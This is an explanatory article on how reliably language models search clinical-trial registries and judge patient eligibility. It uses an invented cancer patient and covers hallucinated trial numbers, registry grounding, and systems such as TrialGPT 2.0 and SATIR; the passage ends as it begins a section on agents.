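# How reliable are language models at finding clinical trials and judging patient eligibility?

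## How do patients reach clinical trials, and what are language models asked to do?

A clinical trial is a study in which volunteers receive a treatment or other intervention under a fixed plan, to find out whether it works and what harm it does. A trial can give a seriously ill person access to a drug that doctors cannot yet prescribe. Researchers need enough volunteers, or they may never get an answer from the trial. Matching patients to trials is slow because thousands of trials are open at any time, and each has its own entry conditions, written in dense medical prose.

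Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do part of this work. Patients and relatives ask general consumer chatbots which trials might suit a diagnosis, though these chatbots were not built for that purpose. Hospitals and research agencies use trial-matching systems, which search a set of trials and compare them with patient records. The reliability of each tool depends heavily on which task it is doing, and it is fair to compare it with people doing the same task by hand.

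### Trials, phases and the registry

Every trial follows a protocol, a document that sets out the treatments, tests, dosages, length of the study, number of participants and eligibility criteria, which determine who may take part. *Learn About Clinical Studies*, an introductory guide on the older ClinicalTrials.gov website, divides these criteria into inclusion criteria, which let a person in, and exclusion criteria, which keep a person out. Typical criteria concern age, the type and stage of a disease, earlier treatment and other illnesses.

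New cancer treatments move through phases. Phase 1 looks for side effects and a tolerable dose in about 15 to 30 people, and phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in 50 to 100. Phase 3 compares the treatment with standard care in 100 to several thousand people. A computer usually assigns them to groups at random. Phase 4 follows a treatment after approval. These sizes come from *How Do Clinical Trials Work?*, a guide by the US government's National Cancer Institute. The comparison group in a cancer treatment trial usually gets the standard treatment, and placebos are rare.

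A trial registry is a public database with a record for each trial. ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000 and belongs to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), is one of the largest. It gives every registered study an NCT number, the letters "NCT" followed by eight digits. According to NIH's *What Study Information Should Be Included on a ClinicalTrials.gov Entry?* (2026), the key contents of a record are the eligibility criteria, the interventions, the study design, the outcomes researchers will measure, the current status and dates, and the contacts and sites. The record only summarises the protocol. The study's sponsor or investigator is responsible for its accuracy and may be slow to update it.

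### One patient's path

Joan is an invented patient. She is 61 and lives two hours from the nearest large cancer centre. Three years ago surgeons removed a tumour from her colon, and she had chemotherapy afterwards. Last year the cancer came back in her liver. A second chemotherapy regimen controlled it for some months and then stopped working. Her tumour has a mutation in the KRAS gene, and her kidney function is slightly below normal.

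Joan starts with her oncologist, who has her scans and test results. The National Cancer Institute's *Steps to Find a Clinical Trial* recommends this, but warns that some doctors may not know of trials that would fit. So Joan's daughter also looks online. She needs to know the stage of the cancer and Joan's earlier treatments, genetic findings and general health, and she has to compare all of this with each trial's criteria.

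If a trial looks promising, Joan can call the trial coordinator, whose job includes judging whether a caller is likely to qualify, or her oncologist can make contact for her. Cancer Research UK's *Find a clinical trial* explains that the usual route in Britain is a referral from one doctor to another. Some trials there invite only particular groups, so patients can't volunteer for them.

The coordinator's questions are a form of prescreening, a first check for likely eligibility. Under NIH guidance, prescreening happens before consent and can't involve new tests or samples. Formal screening comes next and may involve new blood tests or other procedures, so Joan has to sign a consent form before it starts. FDA's *Screening Tests Prior to Study Enrollment* (1998), guidance from the US drug regulator, requires consent before any clinical procedure done solely to determine eligibility, including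 taking a patient off a medicine. Patient guides can make this order unclear. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *How to Join a Clinical Trial*, from a New York cancer centre, mentions eligibility tests two steps before it explains consent.

If Joan passes screening, she enrols, and she may leave at any time. In a randomised trial, neither she nor her doctor can choose her group. If her kidney test result is too low, she can't join, and she has lost time she may not have had to spare. A model that reads her existing records can therefore help with prescreening at best, because the test that might exclude her has not happened yet.

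### How many people get that far

*National Estimates of the Participation of Patients With Cancer in Clinical Research* (2024) estimates that only 7.1% of US adults with cancer join a treatment trial, based on hospital accreditation data from 2013 to 2017. The rate was 21.6% at comprehensive cancer centres designated by the National Cancer Institute, and 4.1% at community programmes like the one Joan probably attends.

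Many patients never discuss clinical trials with a doctor. The National Cancer Institute's 2025 brief *Clinical Trial Knowledge, Discussion, and Participation Among Cancer Survivors* reports a 2021 survey of 1,234 survivors from three regional cancer registries. About 78% knew at least a little about trials, but only 15% had discussed them with a doctor or other provider. Of those who had, 47% took part in a trial, compared with 1% of those who had not. Doctors presumably raise the subject most often when a suitable trial is open, so the discussions themselves cannot explain the whole gap. Patients' unwillingness does not seem to be the main obstacle. *Oncologist-Reported Barriers and Facilitators to Offering Cancer Clinical Trials to Their Patients* cites an earlier finding that 55% of patients agree when a physician offers them a cancer trial.

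Awareness of clinical research has slipped among the wider public, according to *General Awareness and Perceptions* (2025), an online survey of 12,887 people conducted in spring 2025 by CISCRP, a US non-profit that promotes public understanding of clinical research. Among respondents who had never joined a study, 78% said they understood the term "clinical research study" very or somewhat well, down from 91% in 2023. Much of the fall came from European respondents, particularly in Denmark and Sweden, so it may partly reflect who answered. Respondents most often chose a doctor as their preferred source of news about studies (51%), but 58% of those who had recently heard of a study had heard of it online. A third of the sample had already taken part in research, which makes the sample better informed than the general public. In a companion CISCRP report, *Deciding to Participate* (2025), most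 respondents were confident of finding a study that fits them, but lack of awareness was still a key reason for not joining one.

The same gap affects trials. Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues (2025), in *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, followed 347 randomised trials that ethics committees in Britain, Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved in 2016. Of these, 108 (31%) stopped early, including 49 (one in seven of all 347) that stopped because of poor recruitment. Poor recruitment ended 19% of trials without industry sponsorship, compared with 9% of industry-sponsored trials. It was also the most common reason for stopping early in two other studies. It accounted for 43% of 2,202 early stops in *Trends and Predictors of Premature Termination of Cardiovascular Trials*, and for 48% of 367 in *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials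 in ClinicalTrials.gov*, which covered German and Californian trials.

Poor recruitment may end somewhat fewer cancer trials than their reputation suggests. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which 22.7% of cancer trials ended early, about a third of them because of recruitment, which is roughly 8% of all cancer trials. In Canada, *The Outcome and Impact of Academic Cancer Clinical Trials* found that only 31 of 350 academic trials (9%) closed early for any reason.

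### Three tasks, two directions

Finding Joan a trial involves three tasks. Trial search picks out candidates from a large set of trials. Eligibility matching checks one trial's criteria against what is known about Joan. Recommendation is a judgement that a trial is worth pursuing for her, which requires more than eligibility. For example, Joan might qualify for a study that only tests a new kind of scan, but her oncologist might reasonably decide it isn't worth the travel.

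Studies often treat judging eligibility and recommending a trial as one task, and Fang and colleagues criticise earlier systems for stopping at eligibility. Their trial-matching system, TrialGPT 2.0, comes from the US National Library of Medicine and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the main tests. Between February and July 2026, it proposed 339 patient-trial pairs for 27 cases before a cancer review board in Chicago. Clinicians judged 327 of the pairs (96%) eligible but put only 45 (13%) on the board's final list. They passed over some eligible trials because the regimen was too intensive for a frail patient, and others because standard care or a more closely targeted drug looked better.

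The number of trials to search also matters. The lists in the same study ranged from 9 trials, which require hardly any searching, to 1,871, while the deployed web version can draw on more than 25,000 active trials with US sites.

Joan's daughter starts with one patient and looks for trials, whereas a hospital that has just opened a trial searches its records for patients like Joan. Researchers call this cohort identification. Both tasks involve similar reading, but mistakes have different consequences. If the hospital's tool overlooks Joan, the trial may find someone else, and Joan will never know that the hospital was looking for patients like her.

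### Measuring success

Suppose five open trials would suit Joan, and a tool gives her a ranked list of ten suggestions, four of them suitable. Its recall, the share of suitable trials it found, is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Its precision, the share of its suggestions that are suitable, is 4 out of 10, or 40%.

Hit rate at K is the share of patients with at least one suitable trial among their first K suggestions. Suppose the tool serves Joan and three others. The first suitable trial is second on Joan's list, first on the next patient's and seventh on the third's, while the fourth patient's list of ten has none. The hit rate is then 25% at 1, 50% at 3 and 75% at 10.

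By this measure, a list with one good trial counts as a full success, even if the other nine are useless or it leaves out four better options. Recall is stricter but harder to establish, because somebody has to check the trials that the tool did not suggest. Fang and colleagues warn against reading their hit rate as recall, since clinicians had labelled only trials that the system rated highly. Hit rate and recall can differ widely. On 126 invented patients, each written by an NIH investigator around one particular trial, TrialGPT 2.0 had a hit rate at 10 of 95%, but it placed the intended trial in the top ten only 70% of the time, averaged across NIH's institutes. Results also depend on the definition of "suitable". In the Chicago figures, precision was 96% when the word meant eligible and 13% when it meant recommended.

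### Why free text defeated older software

Older search tools matched words, and patients often use different words from the registry. *Connecting the public with clinical trial options* (Pulley, Jerome and colleagues, 2018) analysed 101,249 searches on Trials Today, a free website that made ClinicalTrials.gov simpler to search and already looked up medical synonyms. The searches covered 12,649 distinct topics, of which 8,606 matched no condition tagged in a trial record. Some of these were misspellings, and others were more specific than the tags, such as "arthritis in the lower back".

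The criteria themselves were a harder problem. Pulley and colleagues describe them as free text, largely non-standard, and very uneven in detail and complexity. A rule-based program needs structured fields for both the requirement and the patient's value. A criterion such as "no more than one prior line of therapy for advanced disease" doesn't fit into such fields the way an age limit does. Joan has had chemotherapy twice, but the first course followed surgery, before the cancer had spread, and protocols differ on whether such a course counts. Whether she meets the criterion depends on its wording and on dates scattered through her doctors' notes.

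A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and it writes its answers by repeating that prediction. Because the training text expresses the same idea in many ways, the model can connect "spread to the liver" with "hepatic metastases" without anyone writing a rule. It can also process a page of eligibility criteria together with a page of patient notes. These abilities are the reason for trying language models on clinical trials, although a fluent answer may not be a correct match.

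### How well people do it by hand

Trained people find this hard too. In *Cross sectional analysis of clinical trials search results for cancer patients* (Paunic, Rim and colleagues, 2025), three navigators from a Canadian trial-finding service independently searched for trials for the same 18 cancer patients in the summer of 2022, with one person counted twice after a repeat referral. All three searched ClinicalTrials.gov with the same filters for study type and recruitment status, then each tried one or two of four Canadian sites. They chose their own search terms, which were very similar.

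Different navigators got identical results in 5 of 54 searches on ClinicalTrials.gov, and in 4 of those they found no trials. For the other patients, the number of trials found differed by as many as 17. No navigator was consistently better than the others, so skill does not explain the spread. Some of the spread came from the website, where one navigator could run the same search twice within five minutes and get different totals. Wording also affected the results. Searches for "stage IV" and "metastatic" brought up different trials, although for Joan the terms mean the same thing.

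The navigators eventually logged 247 eligible trials. They missed 140 of these (57%) in their first search of ClinicalTrials.gov and found them only on the Canadian sites, even though all 140 were in ClinicalTrials.gov throughout. The first search therefore had a recall of about 43%. The true recall may well be lower, because the count excludes eligible trials that nobody found. The percentages are rough because there were only 18 cases, and some trials were probably counted more than once because the 247 adds up each navigator's finds. ClinicalTrials.gov has also changed its website since 2022.

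Joan's daughter, with no training and only one evening to search, would probably do worse. Paunic and colleagues' service now keeps a master list of trials for each major type of cancer and routinely checks five search sites to keep the lists current. They find this more dependable than starting a new search for every patient.

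## Why do chatbots name trials that do not exist or do not fit?

The Canadian navigators missed many trials, but the ones they listed were real because they copied them from registries. A chatbot can answer without opening a registry, using only patterns from its training text. It can then get a trial's number, status or description wrong, as well as leave out good trials. Joan's daughter could run into any of five errors.

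| Error | What Joan's daughter might get | How she could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated identifier | An NCT number for a KRAS drug trial that no registry contains | Search for the number and find nothing |
| Misattributed identifier | A real NCT number that belongs to an asthma study | Open the record and read its title |
| Closed trial | A real trial that would have suited Joan but stopped recruiting in 2024 | Look at the record's status, then call to confirm |
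| Wrongly described trial | A trial described as open to people who have had two courses of chemotherapy, when its criteria allow only one | Read the eligibility criteria |
| Suitable trial left out | Five trials in distant cities, and no mention of a sixth at Joan's own hospital | Search again somewhere else |

Fabricated identifiers are probably the easiest of these errors to catch, while omissions are much harder because nothing in the answer shows that something is missing.

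A chatbot can easily suggest a closed trial because there are so many of them. PlainTrial's *US clinical trial statistics* (2026), a snapshot of registry data from August 2026, lists 175,638 US studies, of which 24,857 (14%) were recruiting. A tool that ignored recruitment status would suggest a study that isn't recruiting about six times out of seven. A chatbot that answers from memory may do so even more often, because journals and news sites tend to cover a trial when it has results, and by then it has usually stopped taking patients.

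### How a model writes a number it has not learned

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as part of a word or a few digits. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one, without looking up a record. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, contrast this with older medical-coding software, which selects from a fixed list and so cannot output a code that isn't on it.

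Suppose a chatbot answering Joan's daughter has just written the letters "NCT". It gets the format right almost every time because its training text contained a great many NCT numbers, all with eight digits. The specific digits are harder to get right because they belong to one trial, and if that trial is obscure, only a few web pages may ever have included them. The digits also have no medical meaning, so knowing about colon cancer or KRAS doesn't help the chatbot work them out.

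If a trial's number appeared often enough in the training text, one continuation is far more probable than the rest at every step, and the model reproduces the number. Otherwise, the probability is spread over many possible digits, but the model still generates one at each step. The reader sees a well-formed eight-digit number in both cases. A model can also write that it doesn't have the number, but that is just another possible continuation, and the model may not produce it when it should.

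A small chance of error on each digit becomes a large chance of error over a long number. If the first digit of an eight-digit number is always right, and each of the other seven is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, then the whole number is right about 70% of the time (0.95⁷). Even one wrong digit can send someone to the wrong record, or to none. This calculation is only an illustration, because real models often write several digits in one token and their errors are not independent.

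### How often would a false number belong to a real study?

NCT numbers don't appear to include a check digit, which is calculated from the other digits so that software can reject most mistyped or invented codes without consulting a database. *Study IDs*, a help page on searching the registry, describes the format without mentioning one. If that description is complete, any eight digits make a well-formed NCT number, and the only way to check whether it belongs to a real trial is to look it up.

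Looking up a false number will expose it only if no real study has that number. The registry held 593,334 studies on 10 July 2026, according to its own statistics, quoted by MedDeviceGuide (2026), a website about medical devices. Eight digits allow 100 million numbers, so a completely random one would belong to a real study 0.6% of the time.

That estimate is too low for a chatbot, because NCT numbers issued so far begin with 0 and a model would reproduce this pattern. Only 10 million numbers begin with 0, and 593,334 of them belong to real studies, so a random one has a 5.9% chance (about one in 17) of matching a study. The chance is a little higher if the model also stays below the highest number in use. With a ceiling of 8 million, for instance, it would be 7.4%. In a list of ten random numbers beginning with 0, the chance that at least one belongs to a real study is 1 − (1 − 0.059)¹⁰,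 or about 46%.

Almost any study found this way would be irrelevant to Joan. It might not test a treatment, since about a quarter of the registry's entries are not interventional studies.

The registry has also grown by roughly 3,800 studies a month since April 2024. Its statistics page, *Trends, Charts, and Maps* (2024), listed 492,685 studies that month, when the same calculation would have given 4.9%. A model whose training text ends six months before a patient's question therefore lacks more than 20,000 registrations, many of them for trials that have just begun to recruit.

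Chatbots don't pick digits at random, though, so 5.9% is a baseline and the true figure could be very different. Invented journal citations give some indication. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote literature reviews on mental health, and 35 of its 176 citations were to articles that don't exist. It gave 33 of these a DOI, the permanent code of a journal article. Of these DOIs, 21 (64%) were real but led to unrelated articles, and 12 led nowhere.

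If the same is true of NCT numbers, chatbots could give real numbers that belong to other trials more often than they invent numbers. Checking only that a number exists would then miss most of the wrong numbers. Joan's daughter has to check that the record matches the trial the chatbot described.

### What researchers have counted

Very few studies have directly counted how often chatbots give patients false NCT numbers. The best evidence comes from medical coding, which is a similar task, and from a study of cancer trials designed to measure something else.

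Born and colleagues studied medical coding, not clinical trials. They gave hospital discharge summaries to three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked for the matching codes from SNOMED CT, a large standard vocabulary of diagnoses, findings and procedures. Without retrieval, between 11% and 19% of the codes they returned did not exist in the US edition.

The proportion of invalid codes was much higher, between 18% and 54%, when Born and colleagues counted each distinct code once. These codes broke the rules for forming a code, so they could never have existed. The proportion rose because the models repeated common real codes many times, while most invented codes appeared only once or a few times. When a retrieval step gave the models five real candidates to choose from, invented codes almost disappeared, with GPT-5.2 producing none and the two Claude models one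 each.

In most set-ups, more than 99% of the invalid codes had a wrong check digit, so a short program could have rejected them. The same check won't work for NCT numbers if their eight digits don't include a check digit. About 4% of distinct codes were real but retired, which is roughly comparable to naming a closed trial.

The results also weaken the case that models invent codes because their training text rarely mentions them. If rarity were the main cause, rare diagnoses should have led to many more invented codes than common ones, but the correlation was only −0.04. This may be because Born and colleagues measured how often a diagnosis appears in hospital notes, which may be a poor guide to how often its code appears in training text. They also work for a company that sells coding software, and they used that software to prepare the reference answers. This undermines their accuracy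 comparison but not their count of nonexistent codes, which anyone can check against the published vocabulary.

The closest thing to a direct count for trials is a side result in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026). The study tested whether models can forecast which phase 3 cancer trials will run to completion. To check whether the models had already learned the answers in training, Fezzi showed four models the design of each of 675 trials, with the title, NCT number and enrolment removed, and asked whether they recognised the trial and, if so, for its name, number and outcome.

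| Model (October 2026) | Replied that it recognised the trial | Gave the exact NCT number |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 604 of 675 | 468 (69%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 616 of 675 | 426 (63%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 671 of 672 | 313 (46%) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 615 of 675 | 289 (43%) |

These scores are impressive because nobody can deduce the eight digits of an NCT number from a trial's design. The models must have learned them, so a model writing from memory can now recall some NCT numbers instead of only guessing. But asking the models whether they recognised a trial was almost useless, because they answered yes for 89% to 99% of trials. Subtracting one column from the other shows that Claude Opus 5.5 reported recognising at least 136 trials for which it did not give the right number. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the figure is at least 358, more than half of the trials.

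The prompt allowed the models to leave the number blank. Fezzi does not report how many of those remaining replies left it blank and how many gave a wrong number, or whether the wrong numbers belonged to other studies. The study's data include every reply, so someone could still do the count.

Even then, it would probably overstate the models' ability. All 675 were phase 3 trials with posted results, and such trials usually lead to papers and press releases. Joan needs a trial that is still recruiting, perhaps a small phase 1 study that hardly anyone has written about.

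### Real trials, wrong descriptions

Even when a trial and its number are real, a chatbot may describe the trial incorrectly. *Benchmarking ChatGPT-4 on a radiation oncology in-training exam* (Huang, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) reports an early example. ChatGPT-3.5 answered one exam question correctly but supported its answer with results from NSABP B-51, a breast cancer trial that had not yet published any.

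Another question was which type of tumour had benefited most from adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy in the PORTEC-3 trial. ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 gave different wrong answers, although both answered that they were familiar with the trial when asked. After Huang and colleagues pasted the trial's abstract into the conversation, both gave the right answer.

These models are long out of date, but the problem persists. When the models in Fezzi's study gave a definite outcome for a trial, they were right 72% to 87% of the time. They reported far too often that a trial had stopped early. Of the trials that Claude Opus 5.5 listed as terminated, 30% had actually been completed, as had 53% of those listed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Such a mistake could lead a family to rule out a good treatment option.

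Pasting in the abstract worked for PORTEC-3. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) tested whether models describe a trial faithfully when given its registry record, using 200 completed trials in cancer, mental health and type 2 diabetes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote three summaries of every trial, one each for doctors, patients and insurers, for a total of 1,800. Williams gave the models the main parts of each record, including the results, and told them to use nothing else.

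An annotator then rated 51 of the outputs on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The outputs scored lowest on avoiding unsupported claims, with a mean of 1.55. They averaged 2.29 for accuracy about numerical results and 2.73 for the handling of statistical claims.

The score of 1.55 is an average rating of whole summaries on a scale that starts at 1, so it can't be read as a share of the text. NeuronFeed, a news site, misread it to mean that nearly half of the generated content had no support in the trial data, a rate the paper does not report.

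For 51 whole-number ratings to average 1.55, between 23 and 37 of them must have been 1s. The annotator therefore saw a clear violation, possibly only a single sentence, in between 45% and 73% of the rated summaries. Those are poor results for models that had the record to work from, but they depend on one person's reading of 51 outputs, and at least one of the models, GPT-4o, is old.

Counting hallucinations by sentence rather than by summary can give a very different rate. Williams cites an earlier study in which clinicians found hallucinations in only 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from clinical summaries. The tasks and models differ, but a low rate per sentence can still leave hallucinations in a fair number of summaries. Williams studied summaries of finished trials, where models may be tempted to overstate results. Joan's daughter would be asking about entry conditions and sites, and the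 benchmark did not test how faithfully models report those.

### Suitable trials left out

In an early test, *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Hung, Kuperman and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the diagnosis, stage, biomarkers and treatment setting for 178 consecutive new cases from a weekly conference at Memorial Sloan Kettering between November 2023 and January 2024. They asked it for possible trials and compared its answers with what the oncologists at the conference had recommended. When GPT-4 answered from memory, its precision and recall were both 0%, meaning none of the trials it named matched the oncologists' recommendations. A version connected to the hospital's database of trials reached 63% precision and 100% recall.

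Hung and colleagues attribute GPT-4's zero to answers that were not specific to the hospital's own trials, of which there were 56 for these cancers. GPT-4 had no list of those trials, so a real and suitable trial in another city would have counted as a failure. The study did not count false trial numbers, so the zero does not show how many trials GPT-4 invented.

Retrieval alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the team also fine-tuned the connected version (trained it further) on 1,120 examples about the same 56 trials. The 63% is an average of results that ranged from 73% for head and neck cancers proper to 33% for thyroid cancers. The study is best treated as history, but it illustrates one lasting reason why chatbots suggest trials that don't fit: they often have no up-to-date list of trials open near the patient.

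Current chatbots can search the web, so in principle they can find such a list. Fang and colleagues tested this on 22 and 23 May 2026 with NIH-TrialBench, the same set of 126 invented patients they had used for TrialGPT 2.0. They opened a new chat for each patient and told the chatbot to search the NIH Clinical Center's online registry, Search the Studies, and return only the NCT numbers of ten recommended trials. They again measured how often the ten included the patient's intended trial.

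ChatGPT-5.5 Thinking found the intended trial 43% of the time and Gemini-3.5 Flash 21% of the time, compared with 54% for the first version of TrialGPT and 70% for TrialGPT 2.0. Ten trials drawn at random from the test's list of 1,373 would have included the intended one less than 1% of the time, so both chatbots did much better than chance. But even though they were told exactly where to look, both left out the intended trial for most patients.

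The size of the gap may be misleading for two reasons. The team that made TrialGPT 2.0 also built the test, although 24 NIH investigators wrote the patient descriptions and the team finalized the system's matching instructions beforehand. More importantly, TrialGPT 2.0 was given all 1,373 trials and compared each one with the patient, whereas the chatbots had to find the trials through a website. A chatbot that had trouble searching the site would score badly even if its medical judgement was good. This hardly matters to a family using the chatbot, because the search problems would affect them too, but the scores can't separate poor searching from poor matching.

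A system that misses the intended trial may still suggest another that suits the patient. TrialGPT 2.0 listed at least one suitable trial in its top 10 for 95% of patients, compared with 70% for the intended trial. The equivalent figure for the chatbots is unknown because clinicians reviewed only TrialGPT's suggestions.

The comparison also doesn't show how many of the chatbots' trial numbers were false. Fang and colleagues checked whether the intended trial's number was among the ten, but they don't report checking whether the other nine trials existed, were recruiting or suited the patient. They ran Gemini in its extended thinking mode because the standard mode did not reliably return valid trial recommendations, so a relative who uses the standard mode might well do worse than 21%.

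Newer models have come out since May. When Fezzi requested Gemini 3.5 Flash through Google's programming interface in October 2026, the response came from the newer 3.6 Flash. There seem to be no published NIH-TrialBench results for it or other newer chatbots, although anyone can run the public test set.

However, TrialGPT 2.0 beat ChatGPT-5.5 Thinking while running on the older GPT-4.1, so its lead probably comes from the system around the model, especially the complete list of trials and the separate comparison of each trial with the patient.

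## What does connecting a model to a trial registry fix, and what does it leave?

Connecting a chatbot to a trial registry almost completely stops it from inventing NCT numbers, which it can do when it writes them from memory. In this approach, called registry grounding, software first retrieves trial records and the model then answers from them. Hung and colleagues' connected version of GPT-4 worked in much the same way, using a hospital's own list of trials. The search can still miss a good trial, and a record may be months out of date even if the model reads it perfectly.

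### A grounded search, step by step

*Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* (Leach, Klusty and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype at the University of Kentucky that runs on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Given Joan's records, the model would first extract 14 kinds of information, including her diagnosis, age, ZIP code, biomarkers, earlier treatment and laboratory values. If the diagnosis is missing or unclear, the model is instructed to write "Need more info" instead of guessing.

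The system then turns these facts into search terms. An early version searched only for the exact diagnosis in the notes and found few trials, because registry records often use another name for the same disease. For example, a search for "adenocarcinoma of the bronchus" can miss trials for "non-small cell lung cancer". The system now starts with the exact diagnosis and then tries broader names and synonyms.

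Each search is also limited to trials that are recruiting, have a US site and accept the patient's age and sex. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps these details in separate fields, so ordinary software can filter on them. With the default filter, Joan's candidate trials could be anywhere in the United States. Across 30 AI-generated patient records, the searches produced an average of 950 candidate trials per patient, about ten times as many as before the team added synonyms. That average shows how wide the search is, but not how many of the trials would suit a patient.

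No coordinator could read 950 records for one patient, so the model compares each trial's criteria with the patient's information. *The Daily Dose* (2026) describes a tool for radiation oncologists that presents the results in a fixed template. For each trial, the template gives the NCT number, the title, a link, and a summary of which criteria the patient meets, which are unknown and which don't apply.

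The template also has separate messages for a search that found nothing, a search that failed because of an error, and a patient whose age and sex the tool couldn't retrieve. These distinctions matter because Joan's family may stop looking if a chatbot reports a failed search as "no trials found".

### How TrialGPT shortens the list

Comparing a patient with every trial in a large registry is slow and expensive, so most systems shorten the list first. *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the original TrialGPT, tested mainly with GPT-4, which does this with a hybrid search. The model reads the patient's notes and lists up to 32 keywords in order of importance. Software then searches for each keyword using both BM25, which looks for matching words, and MedCPT, a neural network for medical searches that compares meanings.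 MedCPT can connect "liver metastases" with "hepatic spread" even though the phrases share no words.

Each method ranks the trials for each keyword, and a formula combines the ranks into one score per trial:

score = sum of 1 / (i × (rank + 20))

The sum covers every keyword and both search methods. The letter i is the keyword's position in the list, so the second keyword counts half as much as the first and the third counts a third as much. Adding 20 stops a single first place from dominating the score. For the top keyword, a first place is worth 1/21 and a second place is worth 1/22. Without the 20, a first place would be worth twice as much as a second.

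Suppose the model wrote only two keywords for Joan, "KRAS-mutant colorectal cancer" and "liver metastases", and the two methods ranked three invented trials like this:

| Invented trial | Keyword 1: rank by words, by meaning | Keyword 2: rank by words, by meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: a KRAS drug, in a record that uses the first keyword's wording | 1, 2 | 30, 25 | 0.114 |
| Y: a drug for "RAS-altered bowel adenocarcinoma with hepatic spread" | 40, 1 | 50, 1 | 0.095 |
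| Z: liver surgery for patients with any cancer | 60, 40 | 1, 2 | 0.076 |

Trial X gets 1/21 + 1/22 for the first keyword and half of (1/50 + 1/45) for the second, which adds up to 0.114. Trial Y would suit Joan too, but its record uses different words, so BM25 alone would rank it last, with a score of 0.024 against 0.036 for the surgery trial. Adding the search by meaning lifts Trial Y to second place.

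Jin and colleagues tested this on 183 synthetic patients from three public collections. On average, the top 500 trials included 86% of the relevant ones when the system searched with keywords written by GPT-4, and 50% when it searched with the unedited patient notes. GPT-4's keywords also worked better than clinicians' keywords in the one collection that had them.

To find at least 90% of the relevant trials, the system had to keep 5.5% of the collection. At that rate, the model would have to read about 1,265 of the roughly 23,000 active trials in the United States for each patient, and the search could still miss up to a tenth of the relevant ones. The test collections also didn't account for location or recruitment status, so a closed trial in another country could count as a success. Jin and colleagues leave those checks to ordinary database filters.

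Fang and colleagues explain that TrialGPT 2.0 shortens a list of trials only if it contains more than 1,500. Otherwise the system compares the patient with every trial, so the search stage couldn't have excluded the intended trial in the comparison with ChatGPT and Gemini. Of the lists that the participating clinics and patient services used, only Chicago's, with 1,871 trials, needed shortening. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well the system would search the 25,000 trials in its web version.

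### Turning criteria into constraints

Search by similarity can match a patient to a trial that excludes her. Joan's notes closely resemble a trial that excludes anyone with "prior chemotherapy for metastatic disease", because both mention that treatment. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *SATIR* by treating eligibility criteria as conditions that a patient must satisfy.

The system uses a language model (mostly GPT-4.1) to split each trial's criteria into separate statements and link the medical terms to SNOMED CT. The model then rewrites each statement as a formal constraint with a variable, a comparison and a value, such as a current haemoglobin A1c (a measure of blood sugar) below 7.0. A typical trial's constraints take up about 360 lines of code. The model converts the patient's record in a similar way, and a database query looks for trials whose constraints fit the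 patient. With 3,621 trials, the query takes 146 milliseconds per patient.

Patient records are always incomplete, so SATIR needs a rule for missing facts. It assumes that doctors write down anything important, and a language model judges what counts as important. If Joan's notes don't mention a heart transplant, SATIR can assume she hasn't had one, but if they omit a minor detail, it leaves the question open. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a patient whose record lists only "appendicitis". The patient can match a trial for acute appendicitis, because a doctor might well leave out "acute", but not a trial for ruptured appendicitis, because a doctor would have recorded the rupture.

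The main test used SIGIR 2016, a public collection with 59 synthetic patients. A trial counted as useful if the patient was eligible and the trial treated the patient's main complaint. SATIR found an average of 3.25 useful trials per patient, compared with 2.17 for TrialGPT's search method. It found more than TrialGPT for 20 patients, the same number for 33 and fewer for 6. Both systems suggested about 36 trials per patient, so more than 90% of SATIR's suggestions were not useful. SATIR still needs a second stage, in which a model reads the full text of each remaining trial.

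Zhou and colleagues compared SATIR with the search stage of the first TrialGPT, not with TrialGPT 2.0. They also cut TrialGPT's list to the same length as SATIR's, although TrialGPT's search stage was designed to pass on hundreds of trials. When they allowed TrialGPT 200 trials per patient, it still missed 253 patient-trial pairs that SATIR had found, and it found 74 that SATIR had missed.

GPT-5 decided which trials were useful, which could be a problem because it also helped to build the constraints. Two clinicians checked 27 of its decisions, and one accepted 25 and the other 24. A test on part of another collection, TREC 2022, is more reassuring because people had labelled the trials. SATIR found 45% of the eligible trials in that test and TrialGPT found 14%, again with lists of equal length. SATIR's advantage is therefore probably real, but 45% is far below the 94% recall it reached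 on SIGIR 2016, where the total included only useful trials that at least one of the competing systems had found.

When SATIR gets one of its strict constraints wrong, it removes the trial from the results, whereas a similarity search that misjudges a trial usually just ranks it lower. Zhou and colleagues analysed 57 clear misses and traced 14 to mistakes in converting the patient's record and 13 to mistakes in converting the trial's criteria. Joan could easily lose a trial this way, since it is debatable whether her first course of chemotherapy counts as a line of therapy. But an expert can look up exactly which constraint excluded a trial, while it is very hard to work out why a trial got a low similarity score.

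### Agents and chatbot connectors

The systems described so far follow a fixed sequence of steps. An agent is a model that chooses its own next step, for example by running another search when the first one fails. In *ClinAgent*, Vaccarella, Cantini and colleagues (2026) built an agent that searches ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed, a database of medical papers, while answering questions from clinicians and researchers. They tested it with Gemini 3.0 Flash and with DeepSeek V3.2 in its standard and "thinking" modes.

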